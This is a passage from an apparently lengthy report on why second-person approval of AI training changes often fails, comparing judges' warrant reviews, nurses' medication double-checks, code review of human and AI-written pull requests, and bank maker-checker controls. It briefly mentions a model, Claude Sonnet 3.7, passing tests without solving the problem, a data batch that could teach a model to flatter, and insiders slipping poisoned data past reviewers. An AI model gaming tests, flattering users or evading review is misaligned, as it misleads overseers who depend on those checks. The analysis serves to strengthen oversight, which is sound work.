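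The players found most of the more common items, so they weren't generally inattentive. They seem to have adjusted their search to how often each kind of item appeared. An approver could do the same without knowing it. Someone who regularly catches broken tests and misconfigured graders gets practice at looking for those problems, but success at this is weak evidence that they would notice a poisoned batch. The players also knew what the rare items looked like. Most approvers have never seen a tampered training change, and the person who made it would have tried to make it look ordinary.

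### Three minutes for a search warrant

The experiments don't show how responsible professionals behave when approval is part of their job and a mistake can hurt someone. American judges who review search warrants are a useful comparison. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone must usually swear a written statement, called an affidavit, and a judge must decide whether it gives good enough reason for the search. The judge works from what the officer has written, and the person whose home or phone would be searched doesn't know about the request.

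de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied 33,465 applications that officers in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when each of nearly 120 judges and magistrates opened an application and when they decided. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first attempt and over 98% eventually. Taking length and complexity into account, the researchers estimate that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the warrants they approved.

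Some quick reviews have innocent explanations. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that one judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before approving the search of a massage parlour. Court officials told the newspaper that a judge might already have read and rejected an earlier version, or seen the same facts in another application from the same investigation. De Figueiredo and colleagues checked for resubmissions, repeated or unnecessary text, and simple drink-driving warrants, and their conclusion held.

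The researchers don't claim that the judges were rubber-stamping applications. Judges sent nearly 7% of applications back the first time, and a few went through several revisions. A high approval rate can even result from good review, because officers who expect a judge to read closely will tend to apply only when they have a case. But when the researchers read a random sample of approved warrants, they found some that were unconstitutionally vague, some that relied on uncorroborated evidence, and some with important errors the judge hadn't caught. Nobody planted bad applications in the queue, so the judges' miss rate is unknown.

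Time pressure is an obvious possible cause. Judges have large caseloads, an officer may be waiting outside a building, and warrants compete with hearings and trials for the same hours. In a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings, the median length was two minutes and twelve seconds, so computers aren't to blame for the speed. Workload probably isn't the whole explanation, because some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district, who presumably faced roughly similar demands. Approval rates within a district also differed by as much as 15 or 20 percentage points. These differences suggest that much depends on the person, or on what the person thinks the job is.

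A judge can at least read all of a five-page affidavit in about ten minutes, but no approver could read the whole spreadsheet batch in that time.

### The cost of saying no

A judge who turns down an officer's request may see the same officer again that week, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that judges may weigh how a refusal would affect the relationship. Only the officer's side is present to object, so the judge will hear at once about a wrongful refusal but will probably never find out about a wrongful approval.

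Courts can correct bad warrants, but the process seldom gives feedback to the judge who signed the warrant. A defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases across three states, defendants asked to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69% of all cases. The trial judge is usually not the one who signed the warrant. Judges the researchers interviewed knew of no routine that encouraged them to check whether the searches they had approved found anything.

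When an approver at an AI laboratory refuses a change, or just takes an afternoon to review it, everyone can see the consequences. The job doesn't start, expensive chips may stand idle, and a colleague who may be reviewing the approver's own change next week wants to know why. If the approver lets a fault through, the harm may appear months later, mixed up with the effects of hundreds of other changes, or it may never appear at all. Even if it does appear, the approver shares the blame with the author and with every test that the change passed, while someone who blocks a good change takes all the blame.

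These incentives can make skimming reasonable for the approver even when it is bad for the laboratory. If one change in a hundred has a serious fault, and a 15-minute review would always find it, catching one fault takes 25 hours of reading. That is worthwhile for a laboratory if the alternative is to throw away three days of training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February 2026. The approver, however, loses 25 hours of their own research time, and 99 of the 100 reviews do nothing except delay a colleague. If a tampered change turns up once in 100,000, catching it this way would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time reading.

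## When does a second check of medicines catch errors?

For decades, hospitals have required two people to check certain medicines, and researchers have observed nurses on wards to see how they do this and whether it prevents errors. The nurse who prepares a dose is much like the person who submits a training change, who has presumably looked it over first, and the colleague who verifies the dose is like the approver.

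### The arithmetic of two checks

The idea of a second check came from engineering. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) traces it to theories of redundancy, in which a safety-critical system has a backup in case one part fails. Suppose two nurses check every dose, and each independently misses 20% of the faulty ones. The second nurse will miss 20% of the faulty doses that got past the first, so only 4% will reach a patient.

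This works only if the faults that the first nurse missed are no harder than average for the second to find. If the second nurse misses 90% of them, 18% of faulty doses still get through, compared with 20% after the first check. If the first nurse also relaxes because a second check is coming, and misses 30% instead of 20%, then 27% get through, which is more than if one nurse had checked carefully alone.

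Less careful checking does less damage if the two checks stay independent. If two nurses each miss 30% of errors independently, only 9% get past both. But if the first nurse misses 30%, the second must catch more than a third of those for the pair to do better than one careful nurse who misses 20%.

Several things can make two nurses miss the same error. They may share the same information, so that an illegible prescription misleads them both. The first nurse may say what the answer should be, which primes the second to agree. A junior nurse may defer to a senior one. Each may also take less care because the other is checking too, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. A backup pump doesn't have this problem, since installing it doesn't change how well the main pump runs.

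### 5,140 doses in Sydney

The most detailed study of ordinary practice took place at a children's hospital in Sydney. In the opinion piece *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026), the patient safety researcher who led the study, uses it to argue against compulsory double checks. In 2016, observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it, without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the records with the charts to find errors.

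Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. It prohibited nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check, and it included a flow chart of who should do what. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of the doses (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. An audit that only counted signatures would not have revealed how few checks were independent.

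The primed checks had no measurable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, double-checked doses had slightly lower odds of an error, but chance could easily explain the difference. Errors in double-checked doses weren't reliably less severe either.

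This doesn't prove that primed checks are useless, because only 231 doses lacked a complete check and nurses had decided for themselves which checks to skip. With a comparison group that small, the results fit anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. There were also only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether independent checks work.

The cost is clearer. A check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for someone to do it. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 hours of nursing a day, or A$2.7 million a year. At a laboratory with 105 training changes a day, the five part-time approvers in the earlier example would have slightly less time for each change than the second nurse spent checking one dose of one drug.

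### "I want 3ml"

A nurse who has prepared a dose needs a signature from a colleague, who has other patients to look after. In an independent check, the colleague has to read the prescription, work out the dose and inspect the drug without help. In a primed check, the colleague can listen to the nurse, glance at the bottle and agree. If the hospital records only the signature, nurses have an incentive to choose the quicker check.

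*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) draws on a researcher's 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards. The hospitals required independent checks for most medicines, but staff completed very few. One nurse said that a colleague shows the bottle and says "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", and the other person says yes or no. Sutherland and colleagues conclude that this primed checking arose as a practical way to satisfy the two-signature rule, and call it "performative at best".

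The nurses were short of time and staff, but they also thought many of the checks were pointless. One asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. The list of exemptions reinforced this view. A nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler alone, but needed a second nurse if the inhaler had a spacer, a plastic chamber that makes it easier to use. A nurse responsible for medication safety said that no law required two nurses to check oral medicines, but the children's service had reflexively refused to drop the rule.

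One hospital had introduced barcode scanning to enforce checks, but it had the same difficulties. The laptops were often in use elsewhere, and spilled medicine had made some labels unreadable. Nurses overrode the system and signed by hand to avoid delaying a child's treatment.

Other hospitals have tried to get nurses to check properly, with mixed results. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules. Nurses skipped checks when colleagues interrupted them, when the ward was busy, when nobody was free to help and when the medicine seemed safe. They also checked less when they trusted the other nurse. Junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones for a check, for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their competence.

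In one of the studies, a Malaysian neonatal unit tried to re-educate its nurses with feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure. A year after the first observations, nurses were double-checking drug calculations for 5% of doses, down from 79%. Several other steps improved, so the nurses hadn't simply ignored the training. The study's explanation was that a second nurse was often unavailable and that nurses didn't like to interrupt busy colleagues, neither of which lectures could change.

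An American children's hospital did much better with a check on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate. After many small trials, staff built the check into a pause they already took before each procedure. The share of cases with a second check rose from zero to 90% with no notable delay, and the check caught four programming errors before they reached a patient.

A campaign at a rehabilitation hospital is harder to judge. It gave nurses stickers to sign when they checked a colleague's insulin dose, and documented checks rose from 35% to 72%. But the hospital measured only the paperwork, which would have looked excellent in Sydney too, so the rise doesn't show whether the checks caught more errors.

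### Checks that nurses asked for

The Sydney study also included 1,577 doses for which a double check was optional. Nurses asked for a check on 416 of them. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and errors were also less serious with a check. Most of the difference came from fewer wrong doses.

Only seven of these voluntary checks were independent. Priming therefore can't be the whole reason why the compulsory checks showed no benefit. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt and mentions it, so the colleague knows where to look and has a reason to. At a laboratory, the equivalent would be an author who writes "I'm not sure this filter works on the longer examples". (An insider who had tampered with the examples would not be so helpful.)

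Selection might also explain the result. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who isn't multitasking may make fewer mistakes with or without a second check. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but these didn't include traits such as how conscientious each nurse was.

Selection could equally have hidden some of the benefit. Nurses with under two years' experience asked for more checks, which suggests that some asked because they felt unsure. If they asked mainly about difficult doses, the checked doses would have contained more errors to begin with. Researchers would have to decide at random which doses get a check to separate its effect from the reasons for requesting it.

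### Thirteen studies

Few researchers have done that. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies that had measured the effect of double checks in hospitals or how often nurses did them. They rated three as good. One, from Finland, found that double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error, but it was observational, so it has the same selection problem as the Sydney study. Another was a simulation with no statistically significant result, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure.

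The largest of the 13 was a randomised trial from 1992 that covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. Nurses made 2.1 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when two of them checked and 3.0 when one did, a difference of about one error per 1,160 doses. One estimate for a geriatric ward is that a second check takes 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. At that rate, avoiding one error took about 20 hours. But error rates fell on all the wards during the trial, including where nothing had changed, so taking part may itself have made nurses more careful.

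The trial also recorded an error rate hundreds of times lower than the one in Sydney. The two differed in their patients, medicines and definitions of error, and also in how they counted errors, as the trial relied on charts and on nurses reporting mistakes. Koyama and colleagues note that five of the 13 studies depended at least partly on such reports, which are known to miss most errors. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses anonymously reported their own errors after double checks, while researchers searched the records for errors after single checks. This difference could make double checks look better than they were.

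The evidence for dropping the rule has the same weakness. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that replaced independent double checks of high-risk drugs with single checks. Over 40 months and almost 38,000 doses, reported errors, deaths and lengths of stay didn't measurably change. Each check took about two minutes, down from almost ten. But a second nurse might also report a mistake, so switching to single checks could reduce the number of reports even if mistakes increased. Deaths and lengths of stay don't depend on someone reporting a mistake, but most medication errors affect neither.

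The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks, judiciously, despite the 2019 review. Poor studies of badly performed checks reveal little about good ones, but a hospital also needs to know whether its nurses will do good checks. In Sydney, nurses did them 1% of the time, even though the policy spelled out how.

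None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Only 1% to 4% of administration errors cause harm, so even a large reduction in errors might prevent little of it. Koyama and colleagues note that a double check might be worthwhile because it could stop a rare catastrophe, but that studies of this kind would be unlikely to detect this benefit. This seriously limits how well the evidence applies to AI laboratories, where preventing a rare catastrophe is one of the main reasons to have a second approver.

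### Planted errors

In a simulation, researchers know where the errors are, so they can measure how many get past a check. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient. Some pairs had to give insulin, which required a double check. Others gave midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. Each scenario contained a wrong drug and a wrong dose.

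Every pair in the double-check group noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. The experiment was small, though, and nurses may be warier of insulin than of midazolam regardless of the rules, so the second check may not explain the whole difference.

Two-thirds of the pairs of nurses still missed the wrong dose. A nurse can notice a wrong drug by comparing the name on the container with the name on the prescription, but finding a wrong dose may take a calculation. Nurses seem to avoid double-checking that calculation. In a British children's hospital, they double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but dose calculations only 30% of the time. An approver at an AI laboratory might similarly confirm that a file has the right name without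 working out what the scoring code rewards.

A second person can also make a check worse. In some of the pairs Douglass and colleagues tested, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second offered false reassurance or hurried the first nurse along. A nurse working alone might have acted on that concern.

Pairs did little better in a Swiss training exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues asked 86 pairs of staff from a geriatric department to prepare morphine for a mannequin. They planted four errors, including an expired drug and a recorded allergy to opioids, and 55% to 63% of the pairs detected each one. The department required an independent double check for every opioid dose, but the typical pair completed one of the check's seven elements, and only 29% went back to the original prescription and drug.

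Pairs of doctors found the allergy more often than pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants (75% compared with 47%), but chose the right kind of syringe less often (33% compared with 77%). This suggests that two people with different training might come closer to missing different faults, as the arithmetic requires, than two people from the same profession. The exercise included only 24 pairs of doctors and didn't test a doctor and a nurse together, so this is just a promising idea.

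Telling checkers what to look for can help a lot. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to check a colleague's work. They caught 80% of the cases where a drug was about to go to the wrong patient when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity, but only 15% when it didn't. A prompt can help only with faults that someone has thought of, but the leak of reasoning at Anthropic was one of them.

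ECRI also lists a study in which independent double checks caught 95% of errors regardless of workload or time on shift. That rate is much higher than in the simulations, but it suggests that checks can remain effective despite long hours.

### When pairs try less hard

Until 2026, no trial had tested whether a double check is better than a single check when the two checkers are made to work independently. Westbrook and colleagues then ran such a trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses gave medicines using both kinds of check, in random order, with errors planted among the doses.

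Nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 78%. If each nurse had missed errors at random, a pair would have caught about 89%. The second check therefore produced roughly half the expected gain, even though the researchers had enforced independence. Some errors were probably harder to see, which would make both nurses miss them more often than chance predicts.

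Social loafing also played a part. According to Westbrook, nurses detected about 10% fewer errors as the first checker in a pair than they did alone. The effect was greatest among nurses with less than five years' experience, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they worked alone. Making the checks independent doesn't remove this problem, because a nurse who hasn't seen a colleague's answer still knows that the colleague will check.

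The overall benefit came entirely from experienced nurses, who caught 63% of errors with a single check and 83% with a double check. Less experienced nurses caught 73% with a single check and 67% with a double check. Chance could explain that small drop, but a drop would also result if the first checker relaxed and the second added little.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The trial supports this less strongly than the Sydney study does, because the independent check roughly halved the share of errors that experienced nurses missed. Her better argument is that each set of medicines took five minutes longer and that the nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do independent checks on a busy ward.

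### In the pharmacy

In many pharmacy departments, one person dispenses a medicine and leaves it in a separate area, where a colleague does the second check later. Nobody is waiting for a signature, and the checker doesn't have to tell a colleague face to face that something is wrong.

Second checks in community pharmacies found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, according to studies summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, and about half of those errors were potentially significant. These figures count only the errors that checkers caught, so they don't show how many were missed. Still, a checker who finds one mistake in every 25 to 40 items has a good reason to keep looking.

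A training approval is like a pharmacy check in that the approver usually works alone and at a different time from the author. But the author's summary at the top of the request page removes much of the advantage of this separation.

### Six times the odds in Italy

One survey suggests that hospitals without time to independently check every drug should be wary of checking only the most dangerous ones. Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, asked Italian neonatal units how they checked medicines and how many medication errors they had made in 2020. Eight of the 30 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug reported five or more errors, compared with 24 of the 35 where a second nurse checked only high-alert drugs, such as insulin and heparin.

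Of the units that checked selectively, 69% reported five or more errors, compared with 27% of the other units. The odds of reporting that many errors were therefore six times as high (odds ratio 6.0, 95% confidence interval 2.1 to 18.6). The estimate is very uncertain because the survey covered only 89 units.

Selective checking is hard to blame for the errors. If leaving ordinary drugs unchecked caused them, the units that did no second check at all should have done worst. But nine of those 24 units (38%) reported five or more errors, which is not reliably different from the share among units that checked everything.

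Differences in reporting are a more likely explanation. Units with an electronic system for reporting errors had almost five times the odds of being in the high-error group, and units that allowed anonymous reports had three times the odds. Northern units had more than 14 times the odds of units in the south and on the islands. Nurses' error rates are unlikely to differ that much between regions, and Massenzi and colleagues suggest that northern units may be better at detecting errors or more willing to report them. If units that record errors well also tend to check selectively, selective checking will be associated with more reported errors even if neither affects the other. The researchers tested each factor separately, so they couldn't rule this out.

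Errors could also have led to the checks. A unit that had several bad experiences with insulin might then have introduced a check for high-alert drugs. A cross-sectional survey, which collects all its data at one time, can't show which came first. The error counts are also uncertain, because staff estimated in 2022 or 2023 what had happened in 2020, and about 80% of units had no annual error report to consult.

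The paper says at one point that selective checks were more effective at detecting errors, but later uses the same figures to support checking more thoroughly. A planned British study may eventually give a clearer answer. The ISRCTN clinical trial registry lists a project on removing double checks in hospitals, which received ethics approval in June 2026. The project will first test whether ward staff can and will make the change, in preparation for a main trial.

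## What makes code reviewers approve without reading?

Code review is the closest existing parallel to approving a training change. At most software companies, a programmer who wants to change shared code must first get a colleague's approval. Hospitals often record little more than two signatures, but code review tools log who approved what, when, and with which comments. Researchers have used these logs to study hundreds of thousands of reviews.

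### What the reviewer sees

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the review page at Meta. The code's author provides a title, a detailed summary and a test plan explaining how they checked the change. The page also shows automatic warnings, test results and the diff, which lists the changed lines with additions and removals highlighted. Once one reviewer accepts the change, it goes through further testing and then into the product. At Google, the reviewer tags the change "looks good to me" (LGTM), one of the permissions an author needs before adding it to the shared code.

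*Modern Code Review*, a case study at Google, draws on logs of 9 million reviewed changes. The median change altered 24 lines, and the median developer reviewed about four changes a week. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 400 training changes a day and five approvers, each approver would have 80 changes to review a day, or 400 in a five-day week, which is about 100 times the Google median.

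### Size and order

Reviewers are less likely to comment on a given file when a change contains more files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes, from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a 22-file change has about one-sixth the odds of getting a comment that a file in a two-file change has.

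It's less clear that large changes let more bugs through. Files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a bug fix the next time someone changed them, and files in very small or very large pull requests were more likely to need one. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix. But the researchers measured bugs crudely, by looking for words such as "fix" or "error" in the description of the next change, and by this standard 57% of the files had a bug.

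The order of files, which most tools list alphabetically, can affect whether reviewers find a bug. In an experiment by Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), *First Come First Served*, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug was a missing equals sign. According to the documentation, customers at membership level 2 should get a discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The position of the other bug made a smaller difference, which could easily have been chance.

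The researchers had excluded anyone who spent less than ten minutes on the review and left no remarks, so the remaining participants weren't rubber-stamping. About half of them still missed each of the two bugs in roughly 250 lines of code, and 28% missed both.

Companies that sell review tools often recommend a maximum reading speed in lines per hour. Such rules deserve caution because some lines take much longer to check than others. A reviewer can safely skim 300 lines in which a program has renamed a variable, but may need several minutes to notice one missing equals sign. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the time reviewers spent didn't predict whether they found either bug. But the researchers had already removed many of the quickest reviewers, so the result doesn't show that a one-minute glance works just as well.

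### Workload and deadlines

The busiest 20% of reviewers handle 80% of reviews, according to *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023). Companies have tried to spread the work by suggesting less busy reviewers, with mixed success. Rigby and colleagues report that reviews at Microsoft became 14% to 21% faster, depending on the project, while Ericsson tested a similar system and decided not to introduce it. In Meta's trial, authors often chose someone with more expertise instead of the suggested reviewer. A laboratory that lets authors choose their approvers might likewise overload the same few experts.

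Meta had more success with review requests that authors sent to a whole team. Its researchers suspected that each member was leaving the work to the others, as nurses in a pair sometimes do. In a trial with 12,500 authors, the system picked one suitable person at random and asked them to review the change. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and Meta found no sign that reviewers were rushing.

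These trials measured speed, not missed defects, and the evidence on defects is mostly correlational. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) summarises a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, who found more defects after release in components whose reviews often had little participation. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) adds that defects were also less likely when reviewers had more experience and knew the project better. But a team under strain may write worse code and also discuss it less, so these studies can't establish how many defects a fuller review would have prevented.

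The experiments on deadlines studied tasks similar to code review. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes one in which people testing software by hand found fewer defects in total under time pressure, but more per hour. A manager who looks only at defects found per hour might conclude that time pressure helps, even though more defects get through. In another experiment, people reviewing written requirements under time pressure also found fewer defects, but the difference could have been chance.

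### When an AI wrote the code

Programmers increasingly review code that an AI agent has written. Much of the research on these reviews uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) submitted to public projects, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 such pull requests had no recorded review, and only 16% had any review by a person.

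In projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the figures from Duma and colleagues imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The 61% therefore seems to depend heavily on which projects use agents, and many of those probably have one developer working alone. The reviews did differ in content. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

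Reviewers also let many AI-written changes through without visible discussion. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests, or 22%. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests, after excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 79%, they saw neither a revision in response to feedback nor an edit by the reviewer. They saw at least one of these in 29 of the 49 pull requests by Copilot but only one of the 167 by Codex. Review comments were also uncommon before agents arrived. Of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected by 2022, only 12% had a review comment from a person.

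The neglect of review for AI-written code may also have been temporary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that developers merge AI-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones. But the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes.

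However, much of that review isn't independent. For 40% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with a similar figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author. For four-eyes control, the developer should count as an author, because they chose the task and want the result merged. An engineer who has an agent write a new reward and then approves it should count as an author for the same reason.

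### Do reviewers get used to the agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for approval fatigue in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

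Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. This assumes that comments measure how closely people look, but comments also depend on how much there is to criticise. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and if the code improved, attentive reviewers would have had less to say. Approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which counts against better code as the explanation, but the study didn't measure code quality and so can't rule it out. The approval rate was also only 37%, far below the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts.

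Developers say AI-written code is harder to approve. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 158 of 225 respondents said so, and 42 of them mentioned large changes, high volume or overload. One complained that there was "no author intent to appeal to" when something looked wrong. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests. Reviewers may intend to be more careful with AI-written code but still skim it when the queue gets long.

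### Defects after merging

Studies disagree about whether AI-written changes cause more trouble later. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one, and verified the matches with human annotators and an AI judge. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged AI-written changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were about 1.6 times as high for AI-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.4).

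In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted how many changes were reverted, or undone, over 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents were close to people. Codex had the lowest revert rate in this study but the highest rate of fixes in the other study.

The two measures probably capture different things. Kraishan counted any later work on the pull request's most-changed file that had a revert-style message, and some of that work may have undone somebody else's change. The matching by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is more precise, so their result is better evidence that AI-written changes had more defects in 2025. But developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves, and today's agents are much more capable. Neither study compared closely read changes with skimmed ones, so neither shows that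 rubber-stamping caused the extra defects.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran an automatic quality checker on 1,210 merged AI-written bug fixes. Some agents' fixes introduced more problems than others', but the differences largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the size of the fixes.

### Seconds, silence and "looks good to me"

A laboratory that suspects its approvers of rubber-stamping will probably start with the approval log, but the time between a request and its approval is a poor measure of care because most of it is spent waiting. Among the 400 reviewers in the habituation study, the median time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as they commented less, so someone reading only the timestamps might have thought they were taking more care.

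Time spent on the page is more informative. Rigby and colleagues report that Meta records it, and that a SmartBear tool has done so since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked too briefly for the size of the change. But twenty seconds is enough to review a spelling correction, or a change the reviewer helped plan that morning. A long visit doesn't prove care either, since the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else.

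Rahman and colleagues point out that a file may get no comments because it is correct, because someone read it without commenting, or because a tired reviewer overlooked it. Comments can also be about minor things. The same paper cites an older finding that 75% of the defects found in code review concern how easy the code will be to maintain, rather than whether it works. An approver could ask for a clearer file name on the spreadsheet batch without opening the file.

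At a company where reviewers approve code by writing "Looks good to me", the phrase reveals very little about how carefully they read it. Longer comments may not reveal much more. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed 10,104 comments from the same group of 400 reviewers. As people gained experience and approved more, the comments they still wrote stayed about 18 words long, with no steady decline in vocabulary or technical detail. A statistical model comparing the comments' overall content could distinguish early ones from late ones somewhat better than chance. This means that what people wrote about or how they wrote it changed, but not necessarily that they became less careful.

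These signs are much stronger evidence when the log also shows what kind of change was approved. Someone who approves a complicated new reward after ten seconds, without having discussed it with the author, almost certainly didn't read it. Even after ten minutes and several comments, though, a reviewer may still have missed a fault, as the experiment with the missing equals sign shows.

### A changed line and a changed batch

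A reviewer could find that missing equals sign by comparing the line with the documentation just above it, then confirm the bug in seconds by running the code for a customer at level 2. The reviewer could therefore see both the intended and the actual result before approving the change.

The spreadsheet batch is a one-line diff, so a limit on changed lines would let it through. A reviewer who opens the file that the line points to can find faults that are visible in a single example, such as a wrong formula, but other faults exist only in the batch as a whole. If 15,000 of the 20,000 answers begin by praising the question, each may look friendly, but together they could teach the model to flatter. The batch's effect also depends on the model and the other data in the run, and no documentation can specify what the model should learn from any one example.

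A new reward lies somewhere in between. It is partly code, so an approver can read it and run it on a few answers, which might reveal that it gives points for the wrong thing. It is much harder to predict what a model will find after a million attempts to raise its score. The tests that Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to pass without solving the problem may have looked reasonable to whoever wrote them.

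Mistakes in a training run are also harder to undo. A software team can usually restore the old lines, although it may still have to repair damage from the bug. Deleting the spreadsheet batch from the settings doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. If the laboratory notices the problem, it has to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training since then. A check before the run is therefore worth more than a check before merging ordinary code.

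### What the approver needs beside the diff

Highlighting draws a code reviewer's attention to what has changed. A request page could do something similar for data with an automatic summary that compares the new batch with earlier ones. It might list the topics, people and companies that the new batch mentions unusually often. Suppose 3% of the spreadsheet examples mention the same politician. A small random sample could easily miss them, but a simple count would make the pattern obvious. (An insider could avoid the name, so this works better against accidents.)

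Besides a random sample, the page should show the most unusual examples. When a reward changes, the most useful examples are probably answers that the old and new versions score very differently, along with the highest-scoring answers from a trial run. The approver could also submit a few answers that deliberately cheat and see how they score.

To find out what the batch does to a model, the laboratory has to train one. It can take two copies of a small model, train one with the batch and the other without it, and give both the same test questions. The test needs many questions. If the batch raises the share of flattering answers from 2% to 4%, a test with 100 questions would produce about two flattering answers from the model trained without the batch and four from the model trained with it, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions, the counts would be about 20 and 40,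 which would be hard to dismiss as luck.

If a batch taught the model to respond harmfully to one question in 10,000, even a test of 1,000 questions would miss it about 90% of the time. A small model may also fail to pick up a behaviour that a larger one would learn from the same data. A clean trial is therefore weaker evidence for a batch than a passed test is for a line of code.

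## Why have two-person approvals at banks let through large errors?

Banks usually apply four-eyes control to payments through an arrangement called maker-checker. One employee (the maker) enters a transaction into the bank's software, and another (the checker) must approve it before it takes effect. For some payments, banks add a third person and call the rule six-eyes. These approvals are meant to stop theft as well as typing errors.

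A payment is far easier to check than a training change. It consists of an amount, a recipient and a few account numbers, which a checker can compare with the customer's instruction in a minute or two. So the length of the material can't explain why a bank's approvers let through an error of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Checkers and auditors

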